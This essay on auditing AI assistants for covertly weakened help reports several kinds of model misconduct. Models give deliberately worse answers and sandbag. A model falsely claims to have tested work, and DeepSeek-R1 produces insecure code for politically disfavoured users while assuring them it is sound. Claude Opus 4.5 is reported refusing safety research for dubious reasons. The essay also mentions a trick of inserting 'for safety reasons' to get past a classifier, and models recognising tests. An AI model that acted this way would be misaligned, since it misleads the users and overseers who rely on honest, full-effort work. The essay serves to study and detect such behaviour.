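# Synthetic Probes or Real Traffic: How to Detect Covertly Weakened Help from AI Assistants

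## What covertly weakened help is and how an auditor might look for it

An AI assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT answers requests in ordinary language using a large language model, a neural network trained to produce text. The assistant can decline a request for help that its maker wants to restrict. It can also answer in its usual tone and at its usual length but give less help than it could, such as code that works but runs slowly, or general advice when the model could have been specific. Covertly weakened help is an answer that the model or its provider deliberately makes worse than the system could give, without telling the user.

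In an open refusal, by contrast, the user learns that the assistant is withholding something. Saying "I can't help with that" is an open refusal, and so is switching to a weaker model if a notice tells the user. The weaker model's answer may be poor, but the user knows why and can go elsewhere.

Assistants also give bad answers that nobody intended. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the test results and safety disclosures published with the model, describes a case from internal use in which the model reported a software release as healthy without sufficient checks, and another in which it claimed to have tested work end to end when it had not. Carelessness is enough to explain the first case and perhaps the second, but a user might well suspect sabotage in either. Bugs in the surrounding software can raise the same suspicion.

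Cost-saving is harder to separate from covert weakening, because it is also deliberate and users may never hear of it. To save money, a provider might shorten the time a model spends reasoning, or quietly serve a smaller model at busy hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, recalls a wave of complaints earlier that year, when Anthropic changed its coding tool Claude Code without fanfare and developers said the tool got worse. A provider cutting costs accepts worse answers in order to spend less, whereas covert weakening aims to make answers worse for certain requests or users. Nobody could tell the two apart from a single answer.

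The basic difficulty for an auditor, whether at the company, a regulator or a university, is that the user sees only one answer and not any better one the model could have given. A mediocre reply to a hard question may be the best the model can do, and it can only be called worse by comparison with a reply the user never sees. An auditor therefore has to obtain or estimate the missing answer, and then work out why the two differ.

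### The Claude Fable 5 case

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for the general public. Both have the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but Fable 5 has more safeguards. In the launch announcement Anthropic described new safeguards in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's outputs). Classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests, would send suspicious requests in these areas to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user would get a notice.

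The announcement left out a fourth safeguard. Anthropic described it only in the system card, which ran to 319 pages. Simon Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduced the paragraph and credited Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it. It concerned requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", the building of the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest stage of training), the infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. For these requests, the company wrote, users would not see the safeguard at work, and Fable 5 would not hand over to another model. The safeguard would limit Fable's effectiveness instead, and Anthropic named three methods as examples:

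- Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for instance by adding an instruction that the user never sees.
- A steering vector is a set of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal activity while it computes an answer, pushing the answer in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is extra training that adds or alters only a small fraction of the weights, so that a provider can keep a modified version ready for some requests.

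Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If traffic means conversations, an auditor who drew 10,000 at random would expect about three with a weakened answer. If the affected organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the two figures would imply that the safeguard affected roughly 30% of it. They probably sent more than average, which would lower the share, but the harm was still much more common for them than the 0.03% figure suggests.

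Anthropic's reason for the restriction, which differed from its reason for hiding it, was a worry about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without equal safeguards. Anthropic admitted it was unsure how severe that risk was, and its February 2026 risk report had already treated acceleration as a hard-to-analyse caveat to its finding that overall risks were low. Its terms of service banned the use of Claude to build competing models, but a ban does little against people willing to break it. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson later added a national-security argument that foreign adversaries should not be able to use Claude to get more out of their own chips.

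The reason for secrecy was that users who can see when a safeguard fires can reword a request until it stops firing. A visible safeguard therefore has to be broader than a hidden one, so it catches more innocent requests and takes longer to build. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, compared a visible downgrade to an oracle that tells evaders what gets through, and quoted a user who said, perhaps in jest, that Fable helped with his research as long as he wrote "for safety reasons" every six words. But auditors also want to know what triggers a safeguard, and whatever keeps evaders from finding out obstructs auditors too.

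Objections arrived within hours. Some critics attacked the concealment. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is misaligned. He also asked why AI research did not get a visible classifier like the other areas, and took the inconsistency as a sign that Anthropic was protecting its market position. Goldman quotes others who rejected the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried about the effect on AI work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy made the charge that AI safety is a cover for monopoly more credible.

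thezvi accepted the restriction and still thought the secrecy indefensible, on grounds of arithmetic. Weakening 0.03% of queries does little direct damage. But if the people behind 3% of queries start to wonder whether each odd answer is sabotage, the suspicion costs more than an open downgrade in ten times as many cases would. He also made a point in Anthropic's favour: every AI company inhibits some outputs through training in ways that users cannot see, so the outrage concerned a matter of degree. That seems right as far as it goes, though a general habit acquired in training differs from a component that singles out certain customers' requests while the product is running. Many people on social media were confident that the true rate exceeded 0.03%. The estimate was Anthropic's own, and a user with a disappointing answer about training code had no means of telling whether it fell inside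 that fraction.

Anthropic changed the policy on 10 June, one day after the launch. It said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It also warned that a visible safeguard would stop more harmless requests for a while. By 11 June it had rewritten the relevant parts of the system card. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this whole category of refusals.

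The restriction is still applied openly. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, app users see a notice when the model switches and a label on the reply naming the model that wrote it. Developers using the API, the interface for other companies' software, receive a refusal with a machine-readable reason. In *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic calls this refusal category "frontier_llm" and concedes that benign machine-learning work can trigger it.

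According to the system card, Fable 5 itself would answer under the original, silent safeguard, but in a hampered state. Quiroz-Gutierrez's press account describes that safeguard as a switch to a less capable model, which could mislead an auditor. Checking which model had replied would not have revealed the safeguard to a customer, because the name would have been correct.

Anthropic built and launched covert weakening in a leading commercial product, so the case shows that it is feasible. The case is not evidence that auditing works, because people learned of the safeguard from a close reading of Anthropic's own disclosure, not from test prompts or a search of conversation records. A provider that kept quiet would have left no such document to read. Crude weakening may leave traces. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, along with signs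 of apparent distress. The launched version did not raise those signs of distress above the level of the unmodified model, so the developer had found the side effect with its own instruments and reduced it before any outsider could have looked for it.

### Weakening by the model and weakening by the provider

In the Fable case, a company decided to weaken the answers. A model can also weaken its answers without any company deciding that it should, because of dispositions it acquired in training. Researchers usually call this sandbagging. Calling it the model's "choice" is shorthand, since the cause is in the weights and is therefore present wherever someone runs the model.

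Tests before release provide some evidence of this. For its biology evaluations, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant of Mythos 5, which lacked the usual training against harmful requests, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. The variant still tended to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the dangerous or dual-use tasks. Anthropic reported in the system card for the successor, Mythos 5.1, that the helpful-only version would "occasionally refuse or underperform" on such tasks. In both cases, the company judged that its conclusions stood. These were test variants rather than products, and "refuse or underperform" combines open refusal with possibly covert underperformance, so the observations are weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet the problem. Anthropic does take the possibility seriously in its own laboratories. The first risk pathway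 listed in one of its risk reports is "diffuse sandbagging" on safety-relevant research.

Training can also weaken help openly. The UK's AI Security Institute found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes refused to take part in AI safety research for what Anthropic called dubious reasons. These refusals also came from the model's training, but researchers who encountered them could see them.

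Provider-added weakening comes from the serving stack, which is everything between the user and the model in a live product. The stack includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places before the user's text), classifiers, the routing that decides which model answers, settings such as how long the model may reason, and the hardware. Fable's silent safeguard was an example of this kind of weakening. Fine-tuning is a less clear case because it changes the model's weights, but a modified version that the provider switches on for flagged requests still counts as provider-added.

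The origin of the weakening determines what an auditor has to test. An auditor testing a bare copy of the model, outside the product, can observe the model's own sandbagging but will miss anything in the stack. Tests of the live product capture both, but cannot easily show which is responsible. The provider is best placed to separate them because it can run the same weights with and without the added component. Anthropic's figures for the open safeguards show how informative that comparison can be. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks, Anthropic measured 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5, and in 20.9% of Fable's trials a safeguard had handed the work to Opus 4.8. An ordinary customer has access only to Fable, and so could measure only the 84.3%.

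### Probes, real traffic and replay

Auditors without that privileged view have two main approaches and a third that borrows from both. With synthetic probes, the auditor writes prompts and sends them to the assistant, usually in pairs that differ in one detail, and compares the quality of the answers. With real traffic, the auditor studies conversations that users actually had. Anthropic's Clio, for example, has models summarise and group conversations so that analysts see only aggregate descriptions. The third approach, replay, takes the opening of a real conversation and has a model generate a new answer to compare with the original.

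Supporters of probes argue that a record of real use contains only the answer the assistant gave, and they doubt that anyone can recognise a weakened answer without a full-strength one to compare it with. Supporters of real traffic object that a model may recognise a constructed prompt as a test and answer it at full strength. An auditor using probes also has to guess in advance where to look. A careful set of paired prompts about medicine or politics would have found nothing wrong with Fable 5 in June 2026, because the safeguard concerned language model engineering.

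Records also have gaps, because some users' conversations never enter them. The two sides disagree about how much this distorts the results, whether a difference found in real use can be traced to a cause, what privacy permits, and who should have access. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, so the records exist. But when the suspected cause is a component in the provider's stack, an outside auditor has to ask that provider for the evidence.

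## The case for synthetic probes in matched pairs

An auditor who writes the prompts needs only an account, not the provider's records. The two prompts in a matched pair differ in one detail, so if the answers are reliably worse when that detail is present, the detail is the cause.

Synthetic probes also have practical advantages. The prompts contain nobody's private conversations, so an auditor can publish the whole set for others to rerun. An auditor can target rare requests. At the 0.03% rate that Anthropic estimated for the silent Fable 5 safeguard, a random sample would need nearly 1.4 million conversations to yield 410 affected ones, but an auditor who suspects that requests about training language models are affected can write 410 of them. Prompts sent through the public product are also subject to the same serving stack as customers' requests, and it affects them in the same way unless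 the model or the stack recognises them as tests.

### Origins in housing and hiring

Paired tests are older than language models. Turner and James (2015), in *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement*, trace them to community audits of American housing in the 1950s. Two testers, one white and one Black, approached the same landlord or agent with matched incomes and requirements, and each separately recorded what happened. In 1977 the US housing department ran the first national study, with 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas. Paired tests of hiring developed over the same period. Gaddis (2018), in *Audit Studies*, dates the first one done by post to 1969, when two British researchers answered 128 job advertisements with two applications each and took care to avoid any meaningful difference even in the handwriting.

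Researchers turned to these tests because other evidence was weak. Once discrimination became illegal, few employers would admit to it in an interview. Gaddis explains that statistics on who got which job were no substitute, because any difference that remained after adjusting for education or experience might come from something nobody had measured. A paired test changes only the applicant's race. Supporters of probes make the same argument about conversation records, because users who mention Tibet may also ask harder questions.

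The housing studies also detected something close to weakened help. By 2012, minority homeseekers were generally as likely as white ones to get an appointment and hear of at least one available home, but agents told them about fewer homes and showed them fewer. Customers treated this way receive no refusal, and one who sees two homes has no way of knowing that someone else saw four.

Landlords complained that testing was entrapment and burdened their business. The US Supreme Court rejected the burden complaint, and Congress had already given everyone a legal right to truthful information about available housing. That right covers only housing, so it does not settle what an AI company owes a tester.

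### How a paired-prompt audit works

The auditor starts with tasks that have checkable answers, such as code that should be secure, exam questions, or medical questions with a marking scheme. The auditor then gives each task an extra detail that should not affect the answer. To test the Fable 5 safeguard, the auditor might ask in one prompt for a routine that moves data between thousands of processors in a weather simulation, and in the other for the same routine in a system that trains language models.

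It is hard to change only one thing between two prompts. The second prompt might reasonably call for different engineering, and then a different answer is not a sign of weakening. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write such variations and a second check to remove those that also changed something else. The check removed 42% of the candidate details.

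The auditor then sends each prompt several times, because a model's output is partly random and the same prompt can produce both good and poor answers. Housing researchers had the same problem, since an agent might treat a tester differently just because the agent was in a hurry or had just let the flat. In a small part of the national study of 2000, they sent a third tester, of the same race as one of the first two, to see how much treatment varied by chance. An auditor can easily do the same for an assistant by measuring how often its answers to identical prompts differ in quality.

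Grading should be blind, with the grader, whether a person or a model, scoring each answer without information about which half of the pair it belongs to. This may mean first deleting every mention of the detail that differs between the two requests, because a program for a Tibetan bank may have "Tibet" in its comments.

The result is the gap, which is the mean quality of the answers without the detail minus the mean quality of the answers with it:

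gap = mean quality (without detail) − mean quality (with detail)

A positive gap means the answers were worse when the detail was present. If the grader only passes or fails each answer, the gap is the difference between the two pass rates.

Suppose an auditor runs 250 pairs. In 190 of them, both answers pass or both fail. In 40, only the answer without the detail passes, and in 20, only the answer with it passes. Counting all 40 pairs as harm from the detail gives a rate of 16%. Turner and James call this a gross measure and explain that it usually overstates discrimination, because some of those 40 are bad luck, as the 20 results in the other direction suggest. The net measure subtracts the 20 from the 40, which leaves 20 pairs out of 250, a gap of 8 percentage points.

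McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues use, can show whether a split of 40 to 20 is too lopsided to be chance. In its simplest form, it squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum, which gives 400/60, or about 6.7. If the detail had no effect, a value above 3.84 would occur only about one time in twenty. The calculation leaves out the 190 pairs that agree, so tasks that are always easy or always too hard add no noise.

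A gap of this kind is good evidence that the detail changed the answers. It is not evidence that anyone meant it to.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the Tibet prompt

The best-known audit of this type is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. It examines DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with downloadable weights. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and the researchers varied it by adding a phrase about the customer, a place or group, or both. They ran each task five times in each of 121 configurations, which gave 30,250 answers per model. A language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).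 A human also scored 85 of the answers, and by that check the language model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

With no added phrase in the system prompt, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's code had severe flaws. The figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt placed the work at an industrial control system based in Tibet, so the share of secure code fell by 8.2 points, from 81% to 72.8%. In one example, for a financial institution in Tibet, the model wrote secret values directly into the program, handled user data unsafely and produced invalid code, while assuring the user that it followed PayPal's best practices. The model also weakened its help openly, refusing 45% of requests involving Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after drafting a full plan in its reasoning.

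The researchers ran the bare model to keep DeepSeek's own filters out of the experiment, so the effect they measured must come from the weights. The study does not show how DeepSeek's app behaves.

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code. It suggests the cause was emergent misalignment, in which training for one narrow purpose has unintended effects elsewhere. Training the model to follow Communist Party positions may have given words such as "Uyghurs" negative associations, which may have made its unrelated work worse. If so, the bad code was an accident of training and not covertly weakened help. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, quoting a *Washington Post* report on CrowdStrike's earlier results, lists other possible explanations: sabotage under government direction, poor training examples from regions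 such as Tibet, or a model that infers for itself that rebels should get flawed code. Any of these would produce the same gap, but more pairs could help narrow down the cause. If poor training examples were the cause, code for a remote region with no political significance in China should be about as flawed as code for Tibet.

The published comparison also changes two details at once, the mention of Tibet and the industrial control system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* gives CrowdStrike's earlier figure of 22.8% for an industrial control system with no location. If both reports counted flaws in the same way, Tibet accounts for 4.4 points of the difference and the control system for the other 3.8. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected cherry-picking because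 CrowdStrike gave the rate only for this very specific scenario and not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings.

### How many answers an audit needs

Whether 8.2 points is a convincing gap depends on the number of answers behind it. Auditors usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For two flaw rates p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed in each arm, with the detail and without it, is approximately

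n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The term in square brackets is the random variation in the two rates. Since the difference between the rates is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. For 19% against 27.2%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.352 / 0.0067, or about 410 answers per arm.

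CrowdStrike had 250 answers per configuration (50 tasks, five runs each). If the baseline also had 250, the chance of detecting a true gap of this size was a little under 60%. The observed difference still passes the usual 5% test, but only narrowly, and it was one of many comparisons. An auditor who compares 120 configurations with a baseline should expect about six false alarms if no phrase has any effect. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which raises the required sample to about 1,000 answers per arm.

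| Comparison | Flaw rates | Answers needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| No added phrase, against control system in Tibet | 19% and 27.2% | about 410 |
| The same, corrected for 120 comparisons | 19% and 27.2% | about 1,000 |
| Control system alone, against control system in Tibet | 22.8% and 27.2% | about 1,500 |
| Control system alone, against control system run by Islamic State | 22.8% and 42.1% | about 90 |

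The last row uses another of the earlier figures from Tom's Hardware. That gap is so large that 250 answers would be ample, but the model refused 61% of requests for Islamic State, leaving far fewer programs to grade. The formula also treats all answers as independent, but five attempts at each of 50 tasks are weaker evidence about coding in general than one attempt at each of 250 different tasks.

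CrowdStrike probably has the data to settle the doubt about Tibet. Its list of phrases contains 13 named organisations, 12 other settings (including no setting) and nine geopolitical options (including none). Testing each named organisation alone, and each other setting with each geopolitical option, would make exactly 121 configurations. If CrowdStrike did this, Tibet appears in 12 of them, and their 3,000 answers, pooled, would be enough to detect a gap of 4.4 points.

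Attempts to repeat the result have failed so far. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz reports no success even with a prompt about a company devoted to promoting Falun Gong. But the grader judged 85% of the code vulnerable without any trigger, which left little room for it to get worse. The team also had no security background and lacked some details of CrowdStrike's design. A second group also failed to reproduce the effect. The DeepSeek study is a good model of how to build a probe, but its main finding needs confirmation.

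### Less detail, different politics, different users

That second group was more successful with medicine. In an experiment posted on an online forum, the researchers took 494 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical prompts with marking criteria, and wrote two versions of each. Both versions asked the same medical question, but one hinted that the user was malicious. In one pair, the user was sorting receipts when they noticed their husband slurring his words. The receipts were for a charity drive in one version and for donations the user had been stealing in the other. The researchers excluded any pair in which the model refused or dwelt on ethics.

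Among the answers that remained, those given to malicious users were shorter and covered fewer points, but what they included was no less accurate. The effects were small and not always consistent, and HealthBench tends to reward length. Results were similar for literature reviews, where models cited fewer papers for malicious users. Models were no less accurate on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, apart from a formatting problem in one model family, and a small trial with code for training models also found no difference. An auditor who used only questions with a single right answer would therefore have missed the effect. Marking schemes have to give credit for completeness, even though it is harder to check than correctness.

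It is unclear whether these models were holding back on purpose. An unannounced partial refusal would look the same and have the same effect on the user. The researchers also worried that a model might just be guessing that different kinds of people want different amounts of detail, so they rewrote some prompts to reduce that risk.

Companies also use paired prompts on their own products. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine types of task. The prompts in each pair approach a subject from opposing political sides. A model scores badly on even-handedness if, for example, it defends one position in three detailed paragraphs and the other in a few bullet points. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 89% for OpenAI's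 GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. The Claude models ran with the system prompt from Anthropic's app, but GPT-5 and Gemini ran with none, so the scores are not a ranking of the products people use. Anthropic released the prompts and grading instructions so that others can rerun the test.

These pairs are less closely matched than CrowdStrike's. The political side is part of the task, and the evidence for one position may be stronger, so some difference between the answers could be deserved. The test is more useful for what it shows about grading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main grader, agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. Yet according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one of the answers looked helpful but did not engage with the request. Covertly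 weakened help would look much like that, so graders that agree with each other may still miss the cases an auditor most needs to catch.

An earlier study, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), tested whether three models answered multiple-choice questions differently when a short biography of the user came first. One experiment varied the user's education and country while keeping hobbies and other details the same. Claude Opus answered 94.1% of science questions correctly for an educated American and 91.7% for a less educated one. For Iranians, the figures were 94.8% and 69.3%. Education made a difference of about 2 points for Americans and 25 for Iranians, and an audit that varied only one of the two traits could easily have missed this. GPT-4 showed no significant change. Part of Claude's drop was visible rather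 than covert, because refusals counted as incorrect answers. Across the whole study, Claude refused nearly 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography.

Newer models still respond to how a person writes, though the measured effect is modest. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 open-weight models writing requests with the same intent in more or less fluent English. Each extra point the prompt scored on a four-point scale for features such as vocabulary and organisation raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a model that picks up a user's style will tend to answer a poorly written prompt with weaker writing. An auditor looking for deliberate weakening has to keep the prose equally fluent in both halves of a pair, or this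 ordinary effect will contribute to the gap between the answers.

### The problem of guessing the trigger

All these audits tested triggers that the auditors already suspected. CrowdStrike tested Tibet as a trigger because the Chinese government is sensitive about it, and conceded that political triggers were fairly easy to anticipate. Critics of probes object that a provider or a model could respond to a trigger no auditor would think of.

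One partial solution is to test many possible influences automatically, as Arcuschin and colleagues did for decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes details that might sway the decision. The system then writes versions with and without each detail and compares the decisions using McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction, on up to 2,500 applications. It stops testing unpromising details early, which saves about a third of the cost. It also discards any detail that appears in the tested model's stated reasons, because the aim is to find unstated influences.

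Across seven models, the system found effects of gender and race that earlier researchers had identified by hand, and others they had not looked for. One model, QwQ-32B, was 4 points more likely to offer an interview to applicants with better Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages. The researchers also planted 40 secret biases in a model's system prompt, and the system found 34. This is encouraging for auditors because Anthropic named hidden instructions as one of the methods for its silent safeguard. But all six misses happened because the filter wrongly concluded that the model had mentioned the bias. Every planted trigger must therefore have already been among the candidates, so the 85% success rate does not measure how often the guessing stage would miss a trigger.

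The authors acknowledge that their system cannot find what it never proposes. It also needs someone to choose a starting set of tasks.

Combinations of details are harder still to test. The Iranian example shows that two details together can have a far larger effect than either alone, and a list of 100 details contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Testing the pairs alone, at 410 answers each, would take about two million answers. An auditor can save effort by putting many suspected triggers into one prompt and, if the answer is bad, removing them one at a time. CrowdStrike took the first of these steps in a follow-up, using a prompt full of triggers to request a web application for Uyghurs. In its main example, the application had a working sign-up page but no real access control, so anyone could open the administrator's panel. Every repetition had severe flaws, while those in a comparable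 website for football fans were milder. The two requests differed in too many ways to identify a cause, but the comparison helped the researchers decide where to look next.

A list of triggers doesn't help if the weakening applies to both halves of a pair. The National Research Council's *Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study* (2002) notes that paired testing cannot detect a landlord's harmful policy if it applies to every applicant alike. Similarly, if a provider weakened all answers about chip design, an auditor who varied only the user's nationality in chip-design questions would get two equally poor answers. To find the weakening, the auditor would have to compare chip design with another task of equal difficulty, and would do so only after suspecting that chip design was the trigger.

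## The case for analysing real conversations

An auditor who works from records of real conversations does not have to guess in advance what triggers the weakened help. If a provider weakens its help with training language models, the records already contain requests for that help, along with anything users wrote when the answers disappointed them.

Real users make many requests that no auditor would think to write. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) used Anthropic's summarising system to check the classifiers that flag harmful use of Claude. The classifiers often flagged harmless conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. If a flag had silently weakened the answer, players would have received worse help, and tests with matched pairs would have missed it because nobody would have written pairs on that topic.

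Real users also write differently from auditors and stay longer. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations from the Claude website. In 81.5% of them, the user gave blunt, terse commands. Conversations about high-stakes work, such as contracts or regulatory filings, averaged 12.4 turns, nearly twice as many as those about trivial tasks. CrowdStrike graded a single answer to each prompt in its DeepSeek audit, so it could not have caught a model whose help does not get worse until the tenth message.

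People rarely write messages in real conversations as a test, though Clio found a cluster of people asking how many r's there are in "strawberry". A model that gives its best answers when it detects signs of an audit would find few in an engineer's ordinary request.

Finally, a random sample of traffic shows how often something happens. Matched pairs about chip design might establish that answers on the subject are worse than they should be, but not how many customers this affects. Only someone with a sample of the traffic could have checked Anthropic's figure of 0.03% for Fable 5's silent safeguard.

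### How Clio turns conversations into clusters

Nobody can read millions of conversations, and most users would not want a stranger to read theirs, so Clio has models read them. To see what information remains afterwards, suppose that Maria, an engineer at a twelve-person company in Leeds called Brightloom, asks Claude to speed up some code. The code passes data between 64 processors while they train a language model. Claude's first version is no faster. Maria points this out and Claude rewrites it, but the second version is no faster either, and she gives up.

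Clio begins with a random sample from the consumer version of Claude. An auditor who wants to know what share of conversations has a problem can draw conversations at random, which gives Maria's the same chance as any other. An auditor worried about long sessions can instead draw individual answers at random and keep the conversation each one came from, which favours long conversations because they contain more answers. A model can also narrow the sample by answering a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it has anything to do with US elections.

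Next, a small model (Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 version) reads each conversation and answers questions about it. Each answer is a facet. The main facet is the user's overall request, which the model is instructed to describe in at most two sentences, without names, places or other proper nouns. For Maria's conversation, it might write that the user wanted to speed up data transfer between processors when training a language model. This omits Maria's name, Leeds and Brightloom, as instructed. It also omits the two failed attempts, because the model was asked only about the request. Other facets include the language of the conversation and a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the conversation is. Ordinary software counts the turns.

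Another model converts each of these summaries into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. Clio then groups the embeddings with the standard k-means algorithm. The algorithm places k centre points among the embeddings, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its summaries, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. There can be thousands of groups. Maria's summary might join 400 others about training on many processors. Anthropic keeps the exact values of k secret because they would help abusers estimate how much coordinated activity they could carry out before it formed its own cluster.

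Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The paper gives no figure for the minimum, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of attacks on Clio's privacy, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 conversations as an example of one that would be too small. If only Brightloom's staff asked about this subject, the analyst would never learn that anyone had asked about it.

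A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then names and describes each remaining cluster. It reads 50 summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside to tell what sets the cluster apart. It might name Maria's cluster "Optimise machine learning training across multiple processors". The prompt again forbids private information, and a model then rates the result on a five-point privacy scale. A score of 1 means that the text could identify a person or a very small group, 3 means that it might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, and 5 means that it contains nothing identifying. The name "Speed up training code at Brightloom" would have scored 2, and Clio would have removed the cluster.

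The last stage arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. A model proposes broader headings, assigns each cluster to one, and repeats the process until thousands of clusters sit under a few dozen headings. The analyst can browse the hierarchy as a tree or view the clusters on a map, coloured by another facet such as the share of refusals. For Maria's cluster, the analyst would see the name, the description, the number of conversations and their breakdown by language or length, but could not open her conversation to look at the slow code.

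Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. They also had a model judge how much private information was left after each stage. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw text contained private information. The figure was about 1.5% for the individual summaries and zero for the cluster descriptions that analysts see. The judge was 98% accurate on 1,237 test examples. These are measurements, and Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy.

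### How accurate Clio is

Anthropic staff checked each stage of Clio by hand. They read 200 conversations, half of them random and half flagged as possibly harmful, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the requests. This is a problem for an auditor who chose real traffic partly for its long sessions. Reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters and found that about 3% did not clearly belong in their assigned cluster.

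To test the whole system, the researchers needed conversations with known topics, so they had Claude write 19,476 chats in 15 languages on 20 subjects, such as financial planning and book discussions. Clio put 94% of them under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was similar across languages, from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. On a second set of 19,488 chats about harmful subjects, it fell to 84%. The researchers attributed this partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which affected both Clio's summaries and the quality of the test chats. Chats written by a model are probably tidier than real ones, so even the 94% may slightly overstate Clio's accuracy on real conversations.

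These tests mostly concern what a conversation was about. One also checks the score for how concerning a conversation is, and there the model's ranking correlated with human reviewers' at 0.84 (1 would be perfect agreement). Neither kind of test covers the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic, which has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights, warns researchers in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) not to cite the published accuracy figures in support of facets that judge how the model behaved. The 2024 paper did not validate any facets of this kind, which an auditor looking for weakened help would need.

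### Clio in safety monitoring

Anthropic's safety team uses a different version of Clio, without the minimum cluster size or final privacy check. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that a small number of authorised staff can link this version's results to individual accounts.

With this version of Clio, the team found a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to write search-engine spam. No single conversation broke the rules, but many accounts were making similar requests about the same topic, a pattern that a reviewer reading conversations one at a time would have missed. The team also ran Clio after Claude gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, and in the months before that year's US election, when the team did not know what misuse to expect. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the public announcement of the system,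 presents this kind of open-ended search as Clio's main advantage over conventional tests.

Of these uses, the check on the safety classifiers, which turned up the Dungeons & Dragons problem, is the closest to a search for weakened help. The researchers had a model score 500,000 conversations for how concerning each one was. They compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers flagged. The two measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, so the researchers concentrated on the clusters where the measures disagreed. The classifiers were wrongly flagging people who wanted advice on their CVs, apparently because CVs are full of personal details, and programmers with questions about security. They were also missing some concerning conversations, including translations of sexually explicit text.

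An auditor could borrow this design, replacing the concern score and flag rate with the quality of help expected given a cluster's difficulty and the quality its users seem to have received. The auditor would then investigate clusters where the help fell well short of what was expected.

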